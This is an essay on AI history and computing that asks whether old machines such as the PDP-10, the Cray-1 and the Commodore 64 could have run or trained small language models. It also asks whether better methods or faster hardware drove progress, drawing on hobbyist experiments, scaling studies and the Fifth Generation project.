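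A model of this size writes grammatical English and usually keeps to a subject for a few sentences. OpenAI built GPT-2 to continue a text rather than to converse, so it may respond to a question with more questions. It also invents facts, contradicts itself and gets most sums wrong. Extra training on examples of conversation helps a great deal. In rdsilver's test in *Koko the LLM Chatbot*, SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a chat model slightly larger than GPT-2, answered 43 of 60 general-knowledge questions correctly. Such a model can exchange greetings, explain a simple fact and tell a short story, but it easily loses track of a long conversation or of an instruction with several parts. A visitor in 1979 could have asked it about far more subjects than SHRDLU could handle, though it would have been much worse than SHRDLU at answering questions about blocks.

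### Old computers that people have tried

Most of the experiments use Karpathy's llama2.c, a program of about 700 lines of C code that runs already trained language models. Karpathy also trained several tiny models for it, with between 260,000 and 110 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models.

EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the company adapted Karpathy's program to run on a 25-year-old Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory. The programmers had to use a 26-year-old compiler. The smallest model produced 39 tokens a second, and the one with 15 million parameters produced 1.03.

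EXO Labs also gives a speed of 0.0093 tokens a second, or one token every 108 seconds, for Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model from Meta with about a billion parameters. The company estimated this speed from the time taken to run a piece of the model that fitted in memory and the speed at which the disk could be read, without running the whole model. At four bytes per parameter, the disk would have had to supply about 37 million bytes a second, which was beyond ordinary disks of the late 1990s. The estimate therefore makes sense only if the parameters were compressed to about a byte each.

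Yeo, a programmer who collects old computers, adapted the same program to Microsoft's MS-DOS in 2025 and tried it on a range of machines. His oldest was a 486 from the early 1990s with 32 million bytes of memory. It ran the 260,000-parameter model at 2.08 tokens a second but could not load the next one up, which needs 60 million bytes. (His version reads the whole model into memory before it starts.)

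An unmodified Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is far slower than any of these. It runs Soul Player C64, a transformer with two layers and 25,000 parameters, written by hand in the processor's own instructions. The program takes about a minute to produce each token, according to adunk's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*. The processor has no multiplication instruction, so each multiplication has to be built from additions and shifts.

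| Computer | Largest model it ran (parameters) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 (1982) | 25,000 | 0.017 |
| 486, 66 MHz (early 1990s) | 260,000 | 2.08 |
| Pentium, 200 MHz (1996) | 15 million | 0.43 |
| Pentium II (late 1990s) | 15 million | 1.03 |
| Pentium III, 667 MHz (2001) | 42 million | 0.89 |
| Pentium M laptop (2004) | 110 million | 1.71 |

These speeds are consistent with the estimate for the Cray-1. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the Pentium III performed about 75 million FLOP per second and the 2004 laptop about 376 million. The Cray-1's peak speed lies between the two, so it should have run a model of GPT-2's size somewhat more slowly than the laptop.

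The tests show that the programs run, but the smallest models' output is close to nonsense. The description of adunk's *Soul Player C64* warns that it will produce broken sentences. In a discussion of the program, one reader suspected that a much older method, counting which words tend to follow the last one or two, would predict text better at this size. The reader may well be right, since a transformer needs a fair number of parameters before attention is useful. The counting method was practical in the 1970s.

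In a similar argument, under a forum comment by delichon, one participant thought that a 1982 Cray could have run a model with 200,000 to 300,000 parameters. They thought this would have been enough to check grammar, complete programs and summarise documents, so people had lacked ideas rather than computing power. Another replied that even the most basic understanding of text takes about a thousand times as many parameters. As evidence, the second participant quoted a story by the small model on EXO Labs' machine, which includes the sentence "I lost my broken broke in my cold rock." The experiments support the second participant. A Cray could easily have run a model of that size, but the model would not have been very useful.

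### Training on a PDP-11

In all of these tests, the old computer only ran a network that someone had already trained on a modern computer. The Commodore 64 could not have trained even the 25,000-parameter network it ran, because at three minutes per token, a million tokens would have taken almost six years.

The exception is dbrll's *ATTN/11*, a transformer that trains on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer of the late 1970s. Its author wanted to know whether a computer of that era could train a transformer within a few hours. The network has a single layer and 1,216 parameters, and it learns to write eight digits in reverse order. This is a fair test of attention because where each digit goes depends only on its original position, not its value.

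The first version, written in Fortran, needed 1,500 training steps and would have taken about six and a half hours on the real machine, or perhaps a week on a 1965 IBM 1130. Dbrll considered this too slow even by the standards of the time, when many users shared each computer. The learning rate controls how far each correction moves the network's parameters, and setting a separate rate for each part of the network reduced the estimate to two and a half hours. Dbrll then rewrote the program in assembly language, replaced fractional arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and looked up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them. The final version learned the task in 350 steps and five and a half minutes, and reversed all ten of its test sequences correctly. It uses 19,200 bytes of memory.

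Careful programming made training about 70 times faster on the same computer, which somewhat supports McCarthy's view that people were using their machines badly. But dbrll knew from the start that a transformer could do the task, worked out the arithmetic on a modern computer and had help from AI tools. The PDP-11 also could not have trained the 260,000-parameter story model, because it did not have enough memory to hold it. Even with enough memory, training that model on 100 million tokens would have taken about 80 years. This estimate assumes that each step of dbrll's training handled one sequence of eight digits, which means the PDP-11 was doing about 62,000 useful operations a second.

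### The smallest models that can hold a conversation

Several hobbyists released tiny chat programs in November 2026, and together they give a good idea of how small a conversational model can be.

Tiny 2.1 is a language model that runs under MS-DOS on a 486 and fits on one floppy disk. August (2026), in *Not-So-Large Language Model Fits On A Floppy Disk*, reports that it has 367,000 parameters, stores 3,500 facts and needs 540,000 bytes of memory. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 wrote the program and Opus 5.5 trained the network. Tiny 2.1 answers some questions correctly, such as who invented the telephone. But Landymore (2026), in *We’ve Found the Only Good AI Chatbot*, reports from a screenshot that it also answered that 17 times 23 is 96 and that the king of France was "Antarce Newton". SHRDLU occupied about 360,000 bytes on its PDP-10, almost exactly the size of Tiny 2.1's network, and was much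 better at its own subject. With so little memory, an expert's handwritten program can easily outperform one that learns.

The journalist Benj Edwards made a chat program with 2.2 million parameters for the Super Nintendo, a games console of the early 1990s. It runs on an extra processor that some game cartridges contained. In *ChatGPT for SNES*, Edwards (2026) calls it "not a useful assistant", since its vocabulary is about 8,000 words and it is often wrong. He also made a game for the older Nintendo Entertainment System, which Edwards describes in *Séance*, where the player questions a ghost. It uses a network of about 150,000 parameters and a dictionary of 648 words. A ghost can give cryptic answers without seeming broken, so the role suits a weak program as well as the role of therapist suited ELIZA.

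Koko is the most impressive of these programs. It runs on the Game Boy Advance, a handheld console from 2001 with a 16.78 MHz processor. Koko writes about three words a second, takes into account roughly the last 190 words, and fits on a 32-million-byte cartridge. The processor has about 5.6 million clock cycles for each word, so it cannot read the whole cartridge each time. Part of the cartridge holds a table of 34,000 opening sentences from Wikipedia, which the program consults for factual questions, and ordinary code handles arithmetic.

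In rdsilver's blind tests, AI judges preferred Koko's replies to those of SmolLM2-135M-Instruct on 18 of 20 messages. Koko had an advantage because it had trained on similar messages, and it answered only 22 of 60 general-knowledge questions correctly. Still, it can chat, tell jokes and answer simple questions using only about a quarter of Turing's 10^9 bits.

Models with about 10 million parameters can sometimes answer questions without such aids. *Rodan Chat* was tested on 24 instructions, and another language model compared its replies with those of the same network before chat training. The chat version won 14 times, tied 9 and lost once. Several of its answers were correct, including that the opposite of hot is cold. But it nearly always fails when an instruction requires an exact format, and it tends to repeat itself endlessly unless the program penalises repetition.

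A model still seems to need roughly half a billion parameters or more before most people would find it useful for conversation on any subject. PocketLLM, which sells an app for running models on phones and so is not a neutral judge, ranks Danube 3, with 500 million parameters, as the smallest model that usually produces coherent sentences, but says it works more like a tool for completing text. PocketLLM prefers TinyLlama, whose 1.1 billion parameters take up 700 million bytes at four bits each. KDnuggets' *best small language models on hugging face right now*, a roundup from May 2026, includes Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that supports over 100 languages. At four bits each, its parameters take up about 300 million bytes. The model can answer everyday questions, follow simple instructions and keep a short conversation going, though it is often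 wrong about facts.

### The earliest computers that could have run one

The answer depends on which of these models counts as conversational. The times below are for arithmetic at peak speed, except on the PDP-10. The PDP-10 times assume six instructions per parameter and a third of a million instructions a second.

| Model | Memory for parameters | Early computer that could hold it | Time per token |
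|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny 2.1 | 380,000 bytes | PDP-10, late 1960s | 7 seconds |
| Rodan Chat | 5 million bytes | Cray-1, 1976 | 0.1 seconds |
| SmolLM2-135M | 68 million bytes | Cray-1S, about 1979 | 1.7 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 300 million bytes | Cray-2, 1985 | 0.6 seconds |

The Cray-2 was the first of these machines with more than enough memory. It had about 2 billion bytes of memory and a peak speed of 1.9 billion FLOP per second, so in 1985 it could have run Qwen3-0.6B at close to the speed of a person typing. Koko would also have fitted in a large Cray-1S.

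Another participant in the discussion under delichon's comment estimated that a Cray X-MP with four processors and the largest available solid-state store, of 4 billion bytes, could have run a model with 7 billion parameters and produced a token "every couple seconds". Models of that size are much better at conversation than Qwen3-0.6B. But the estimate seems to include only the time to fetch the parameters. Each token also requires 14 billion FLOP of arithmetic, which would have taken over 17 seconds at the 800 million FLOP per second that the participant assumed. A reply of a hundred tokens would have taken about half an hour.

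Few AI researchers could have used any of these supercomputers. Ordinary computers reached the same point around 2000. If Yeo's results scale in proportion to the number of parameters, his Pentium III from 2001 would run Qwen3-0.6B at about 16 seconds per token, and the 2004 laptop at about 3 seconds. Both machines had enough memory for a compressed version of the model.

A laboratory willing to wait could have run a model much earlier by keeping the parameters on disk. Qwen3-0.6B would have fitted on three or four of IBM's drives from the early 1970s. Under the table's assumptions, a PDP-10 would have needed three hours of arithmetic per token, and reading the parameters would have added only about six minutes. A question of 20 tokens and a reply of 30 would have taken about a week, or a day and a half on the faster KL-10.

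This calculation is rough, and nobody has tested it. The program would also have needed to store intermediate results on disk for each earlier token, and a crash would have lost days of work. Even so, the calculation strongly supports McCarthy's claim about what the computers of 1977 could run. They were fast enough for a program that could converse a little on almost any subject, though each reply would have taken a day or two. The slow-program argument holds only if the gap is about this small.

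### Where the parameters come from

But McCarthy was talking about programs that people would write. The 600 million parameters of Qwen3-0.6B came from training, which old computers could do only on a very small scale. The table gives times for a Cray-1 at its peak speed. The amounts of text in the top three rows are round figures chosen for illustration.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Time on a Cray-1 |
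|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 100 million | 11 days |
| 1 million | 100 million | 6 weeks |
| 10 million | 1 billion | 12 years |
| 124 million (GPT-2) | 10 billion | 1,500 years |
| 135 million (SmolLM2) | 2,000 billion | 320,000 years |

A Cray-1 could therefore have trained a network that strings simple words together, but not one that holds a conversation. That includes Koko, even though it runs on a toy. Koko's final training took 13 hours on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card made for games. If the card averaged only 10 trillion FLOP per second, about an eighth of the peak of the older RTX 4090, a Cray-1 would have needed more than 90 years to do the same work. Rdsilver's 19 training runs took about 35 hours in total on such cards, and would have taken a Cray-1 about 250 years.

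The small models also depend on much larger ones. Koko's training data included conversations generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Edwards used conversations generated by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. Clean, simple text of this kind helps a tiny network perform better with few parameters. Someone training the same network in 1980 would not have had such text and would probably have got a worse chatbot.

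Waiting for faster computers would have helped, but not soon. In late 1996 ASCI Red, an American government supercomputer, became the first machine to exceed a trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, it could have trained GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens in about three months. SmolLM2, which is better at conversation, would still have taken 51 years. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner reached a thousand trillion FLOP per second and could have trained SmolLM2 in about three weeks. This was nearly thirty years after the first computer that could have run SmolLM2 at a reasonable speed.

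## Could the right methods have been recognised on small machines?

A laboratory in 1980 could not have trained a network that held a conversation, but it could have trained a tiny network. If that network had clearly beaten its rivals, the laboratory could have asked for a bigger computer. The best reply to the slow-program argument is that slow machines hold up the search for the right program. That reply is much weaker if good methods already look good in small trials.

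### Deutsch and Goertzel

In 2012 the physicist David Deutsch and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed about why nobody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program capable of every kind of thinking that people do. Both believed it was possible.

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, Deutsch blamed a missing philosophical idea. He wrote that AGI research had "made no progress whatever" in sixty years, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He was sure that AGI was possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process, including a brain, but the essay gives no estimate of how much time or memory that would take.

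Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch held that people learn by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, not by generalising from experience. For example, he had seen thousands of dates, all beginning with 19, yet he was not surprised when dates started to begin with 20. He therefore thought it futile to build a machine that turns "experiences, rewards and punishments" into ideas. He also thought that a single idea might be enough, because whatever makes humans different from chimpanzees has to fit into a small amount of DNA. That last argument is weak because the human brain may add one part to many that chimpanzees already have, and a programmer would have to supply them all.

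Goertzel granted that existing hardware might be enough to run an AGI, but he complained that weak machines had made experimenting too slow, much as Moravec had said about his vehicle. Neither Goertzel nor Deutsch claimed that a finished program would have needed a faster computer, but they disagreed about where the program would come from. On Deutsch's account, it required a philosophical idea that somebody could have had in 1950 without a computer. Goertzel thought researchers get their ideas by trying things, and the speed of the machine limits how many things they can try.

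Language models count heavily against Deutsch's diagnosis, because they come from the kind of training he dismissed. A company first trains a network to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), describes this second stage as the one that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The forum user gw (2026) mentions in passing, in *gw's Shortform*, that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Language models also handle the calendar without trouble, since the text they learn from covers arithmetic and earlier changes of century.

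Deutsch can still say that a language model is not an AGI, because his definition excludes any program that lacks even one human mental ability. He was also right that the field was short of ideas. The transformer was one of the missing ideas, though engineers developed it without any obvious influence from Popper.

Goertzel's account fits the history better, since researchers arrived at the transformer after trying many designs on fast computers. But the history would look the same if slow computers had been good enough and people had used them badly. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to run the later methods on a small machine.

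### The digit-reading network of 1989

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes, and then tried to improve it with what people had learned since.

The 1989 network had only 9,760 parameters. Training it took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, with 23 passes through 7,291 greyscale images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. When Karpathy reproduced the work on a laptop, training took about 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken digits from a later collection, and he had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

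He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next:

| Version | Passes through the training images | Digits misread (of 2,007) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| New measure of error | 23 | 88 | 4.38% |
| New rule for adjusting parameters | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted at random | 60 | 44 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and simpler units | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |

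The 1989 network gave each of the ten digits a separate score, and training reduced the squared distance between those scores and the correct ones. Karpathy made the network produce probabilities instead, and penalised it for giving the correct digit a low probability. It then got every training image right but did slightly worse on new images, a sign that it was memorising. He also switched to AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters that sets the size of each correction separately for each parameter.

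The two largest gains came from methods that make memorising harder. Karpathy shifted the training images by up to one pixel, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. He also used dropout, which switches off some of the network's units at random during training so that it cannot rely too much on any one of them. Giving each unit a simpler curve for computing its output made little difference by itself.

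Altogether he removed about 60 per cent of the errors without adding data or enlarging the network. The improved network takes no longer to read a digit, but training takes almost four times as long and would have taken nearly 12 days on the Sun.

This is good evidence for McCarthy's side. Dropout dates from 2012, but anyone with a workstation could have tested it in 1989 and seen that it helped. The original training might even have been possible on a PDP-10. Processing each image takes about 64,000 multiplications, and learning from it takes three times as many. At a PDP-10's practical speed, the training would have taken about a week with no one else using the machine.

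Karpathy knew what to try, which no researcher in 1989 could have known. Running the five versions in the table would have taken about a month on the Sun. But an inventor also has to test the ideas that fail, and to repeat the tests, since a difference of six digits in 2,007 could easily be chance. Testing fifty ideas with five runs each would have taken two years on the Sun. Karpathy's laptop could do the same work in about six hours.

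Two years is slow, but it does not explain a delay of more than twenty. A laboratory could have split the runs among several workstations, and workstations soon got faster. In this case the main shortage was of ideas, or of people looking for them. Tools mattered too. LeCun had worked on the simulation program his group used to build the network, while Karpathy had ready-made software that does most of this work. LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

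Karpathy also trained both versions on a larger set of 50,000 images. The 1989 methods then misread 2.7 per cent of the test digits, and the modern ones misread 1.25 per cent. He ran the older version for 100 passes, which would have taken three months on the Sun workstation.

After that he found no further improvements. He tried a miniature transformer of about the same size, and it did worse. He thought further large gains would need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. Several of the best-known methods of the past 33 years didn't help him, because they mostly help stabilise the training of much larger networks.

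### Methods that pay off only in large networks

Until recently, most estimates of progress in methods assumed that a better method helps equally at every size. In some fields this seems roughly true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Modern programs on old computers solved about as many problems as old programs on modern computers. For neural networks, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the computation needed to recognise images to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

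Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated a much larger gain, with better methods making training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain applied at every size, a 2023 method would have let a small computer in 2012 match one 22,000 times faster, and a researcher would almost certainly have noticed.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those gains in small networks and could not find most of them. They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C operations to reach some score and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Unlike earlier researchers, they let f change with C.

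In one experiment, researchers started with a small modern transformer and replaced its later improvements with older versions one at a time. These included its methods for representing word order, keeping numbers in a sensible range between layers, and adjusting its parameters. Most improvements gave a gain of less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself.

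The next experiment compared designs at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The older design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach an easy score and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the difficulty of the target. A transformer without most of the smaller improvements, by contrast, fell behind by about the same factor at every size.

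Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these trends to the computing budget of a typical notable model of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. At that budget, changing from the LSTM to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain, and all the methods together gave a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, two changes whose benefit depends on size accounted for 88 per cent of the total.

One of these was the transformer. The other was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between more parameters and more text, which small experiments had got wrong. In 2020 *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan and others at OpenAI, used fairly small networks to work out the division and recommended too little text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow in proportion. The two rules perform almost equally well at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but the advantage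 of DeepMind's rule increases at larger sizes, and by 2023 it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computing power. Since a well-funded laboratory made this mistake, a researcher with a Cray in 1980 could certainly have made it too.

In 2025, Sanderson and colleagues also sorted improvements by whether they depend on large amounts of computing. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson's team measured a gain of about 1.7-fold from components such as a newer way of representing word order, and suggested that only major design changes depend on scale. They put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 20- to 50-fold for training runs of around 10^19 FLOP.

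The larger numbers are uncertain because the experiments stop at sizes far below those of 2023, and extending a trend by a factor of a million greatly magnifies any small error in its slope. Nobody has put as much effort into tuning large LSTMs as into tuning transformers, so LSTMs may also look worse than they would with equal tuning. The finding that small networks gain little from most later methods is much more reliable, because Gundlach and colleagues measured it directly.

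### What a researcher in the 1980s would have seen

Even these "small" experiments are large by 1980s standards. The times below assume a Cray-1 running continuously at peak speed.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on a Cray-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The 1989 digit network | 6 × 10^10 | 7 minutes |
| Transformer reaching Gundlach and colleagues' easy score | 10^15 | 10 weeks |
| LSTM reaching the same score | 8 × 10^15 | 19 months |
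| Typical notable model of 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.6 million years |

The ten-week run would have taken about 130 years at the rate the Sun workstation achieved on the digits. gw gives three to four months as the usual upper estimate for the largest training runs today. A laboratory that dedicated a Cray-1 to training for that long could have trained one network at the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

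An eightfold advantage is big enough to notice, so a very determined group with a supercomputer might have seen that the transformer was better. But somebody would first have had to think of it, along with the designs that turned out worse, and each design would have taken ten weeks or more to test. Most researchers worked with far smaller runs. If the transformer's advantage keeps shrinking below 10^15 FLOP, it eventually vanishes, although nobody has measured where.

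An easier task would have helped. Dbrll's tiny transformer learned to reverse eight digits on a PDP-11 in five and a half minutes, so attention can be shown to work at a very small scale when the task suits it. In the 1970s, though, a programmer could reverse eight digits with a few lines of ordinary code, and would have had no reason to think that a slow and complicated way of doing the same thing could lead to programs that hold conversations or write essays.

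Some good methods may even look bad in small trials. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defines scale-dependent methods as those whose benefits are small or negative in small runs and grow with the amount of computation. He gives an example with invented numbers: the benefit of a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, might be a factor of 1.1 in one training run and a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude that limits on computing power can prevent people from discovering a method as well as from benefiting from it.

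Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest why this might happen. They took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained networks on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the networks on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better recipes were worth a factor of only 3.7, and better text a factor of 12. But they warn against concluding that the work on recipes hardly mattered, because much of it went into preventing failures in large training runs, such as corrections to the parameters growing out of control or the computer running out of memory. Methods that prevent these failures bring little benefit to small runs that would have succeeded without them.

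All of this evidence comes from methods that people kept while their computers were getting faster, which may have biased it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of dependence on scale with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is what the model can do, T is the computation used to train it, and A is the quality of the methods. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 then changes nothing, because C is 10,000 either way. If T is 1,000, the same improvement in methods raises C from 100,000 to a million. A researcher whose T is stuck at 100 would reasonably decide that the new methods were useless.

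But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods of this kind *because* their computers kept getting more powerful. If so, researchers who expected to keep using small machines might have looked for methods suited to those machines, and might have found some. Karpathy's experiment with digits shows that such methods existed for at least one task, but nobody knows whether they existed for conversation. The experiments therefore support Goertzel on the methods that led to language models, but they cannot show that no other methods would have worked.

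### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A long record from a single company might seem a better way to separate methods from machines. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does this. To calculate the loss, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

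This is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if there were eight equally likely options.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that AI developers would adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. METR fitted two straight lines to the figures and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times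 as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling by about 2 per cent a year to falling by about 14 per cent.

The speed-up is striking, but the loss alone is not enough to identify its cause, because more computation, better methods and better text all reduce the loss. Separating their effects requires knowing how much computation went into each model and how well the older methods would have done with the same amount.

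gw thinks the break has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Larger training runs followed within months. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, methods and machines both contributed, but they arrived too close together for a curve of loss against time to show how much each contributed.

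The record also omits a good deal of progress in methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which this measure does not capture. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. Kaplan has since published a curve for Anthropic's models, which also shows falling loss.

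Davidson describes a test that would come closer to an answer. A company would train a model with its newest methods but only last year's amount of computation, then work out how much computation the old methods would need to match it. In his invented example, the usual calculation gives a gain of about 3.3 and this stricter one gives 2.5. The difference is small because computation only tripled between the two models. Computation grew about ten-million-fold between a ten-week run on a Cray-1 and a typical notable model of 2023, so a method's value at one scale could be a very poor guide to its value at the other.

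## What happened when AI researchers got much faster machines?

If a shortage of computing power was the main thing holding AI back, results should have improved soon after researchers got faster computers. Researchers got much faster computers several times between 1982 and 2012, with very different outcomes.

### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), which set out the plan, predicted that the computers of the 1990s would accept speech and pictures, converse in everyday language, learn and draw inferences. According to the report, such intelligent systems depended on great improvements in speed and memory. The project was therefore partly a test of whether computing power had held back artificial intelligence,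 although the planners also wanted new programming methods.

The planners chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, the computer can work out that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Applying a rule once counts as one logical inference. The planners wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second (LIPS) (Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). Prolog, the main language for logic programming, ran at about 30,000 LIPS on a large PDP-10 around 1980, so even the lower target was about 3,000 times faster.

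A new research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, did the work with engineers on loan from Japan's computer companies. The project took eleven years and cost 54 billion yen, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts to about $417 million.

ICOT met its speed target. In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), a survey of the results by the American computer scientists Feigenbaum and Shrobe, Feigenbaum's summary gives a measured speed of 150 million logical inferences per second (LIPS). Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, put it at about 100 million and warned that these might not be quite the inferences the planners had meant. The thousand processors were spread over several machines, and the larger ones had 512 and 256. ICOT reported that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than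 on one. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) says the program also settled some open questions about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables where every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column.

But the computers could not hold a conversation. *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that the one shown to American scientists that year was the size of two refrigerators and didn't talk. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, said the main goal was now parallel processing (using many processors at once) and related programming, not understanding language. McCarthy had noticed the gap early. In his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he recalled asking at the institute who was working on common sense and hearing that nobody was.

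ICOT wrote trial programs for legal reasoning, circuit design and comparing proteins, but few people used them. A government committee praised the research but concluded that it was too far from what the market needed for companies to sell it within a few years. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had supported ICOT's approach, thought the programs showed that it was practical but not that it was better than others. He partly blamed their "artificial setup", in which the people writing the programs were not the people who needed them. According to Feigenbaum's summary, the manufacturers lost interest because ICOT lacked useful applications and used only Prolog, a language outside the mainstream.

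The hardware also became outdated quickly, because ordinary microprocessors kept improving every year. Tick wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Uchida reports that by late 1993 ICOT's parallel language ran at 3.7 million logical inferences per second (LIPS) on a Digital Equipment Corporation workstation. Forty such workstations had the same raw speed as the special machine.

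Competition from microprocessors explains why nobody sold the computers, but not why nobody wrote a program for them that could hold a conversation. The machines made about 5,000 times as many inferences per second as a PDP-10. If ten rules apply at each step, that speed-up lets an exhaustive search go fewer than four steps deeper, and it does not supply the missing knowledge of ordinary life. The project is good evidence that running a few thousand times faster was not enough for logic programs. However, Moravec had asked for a millionfold increase, so he could reply that the machines were still 200 times too slow.

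### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine at MIT in the early 1980s with AI in mind. He wanted to search networks of linked concepts like Quillian's. An ordinary computer follows the links one at a time, but a computer with a separate processor for every concept could follow them in all directions at once. The first model, which his company Thinking Machines sold from the mid-1980s, had 65,536 simple processors, each of which handled one bit at a time and had only 4,096 bits of memory.

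Hanson raised this machine as a possible exception to Moravec's account, since some AI researchers had used it before 1990. Moravec replied that a handful of AI laboratories had received small, 4,096-processor versions of its successor, the CM-2, and had hardly used them. He had tried one in 1992 with a program that combined a robot's sensor readings into a map, which required repeatedly aligning two grids of data. In half a dozen attempts, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine because the processors spent so much time passing data to one another. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS and was always available.

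In the same year, Moravec's laboratory found programming improvements that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps by a factor of a hundred, whereas the special computer had only doubled his speed. This is only one program, but it is striking evidence for the importance of methods because it comes from the best-known defender of the hardware explanation.

The Connection Machine did better on other AI work. Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg reported in 1987 that it could train neural networks with up to 16 million connections at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2. They too found that communication between processors was the main limit on speed. Another group used the machine to classify answers to the US census by comparing each one with a large store of answers that people had already classified. The program did better than an expert system, which relied on handwritten rules,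 and took far less labour to write. In this case, computing power replaced knowledge that people would otherwise have had to write down.

The Connection Machine is a poor test of what AI researchers could have done with much more computing power, because most of them never had that power. A big machine cost millions of dollars, the small ones were awkward to program, and a high peak speed helped little with programs that had to keep moving data around.

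### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In 1998 Moravec argued that the hardware explanation had never been fairly tested. He estimated that general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the computers in AI laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS because the laboratories bought more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The table combines the machines he lists with the prices in *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998).

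| Period | Typical machine for AI | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
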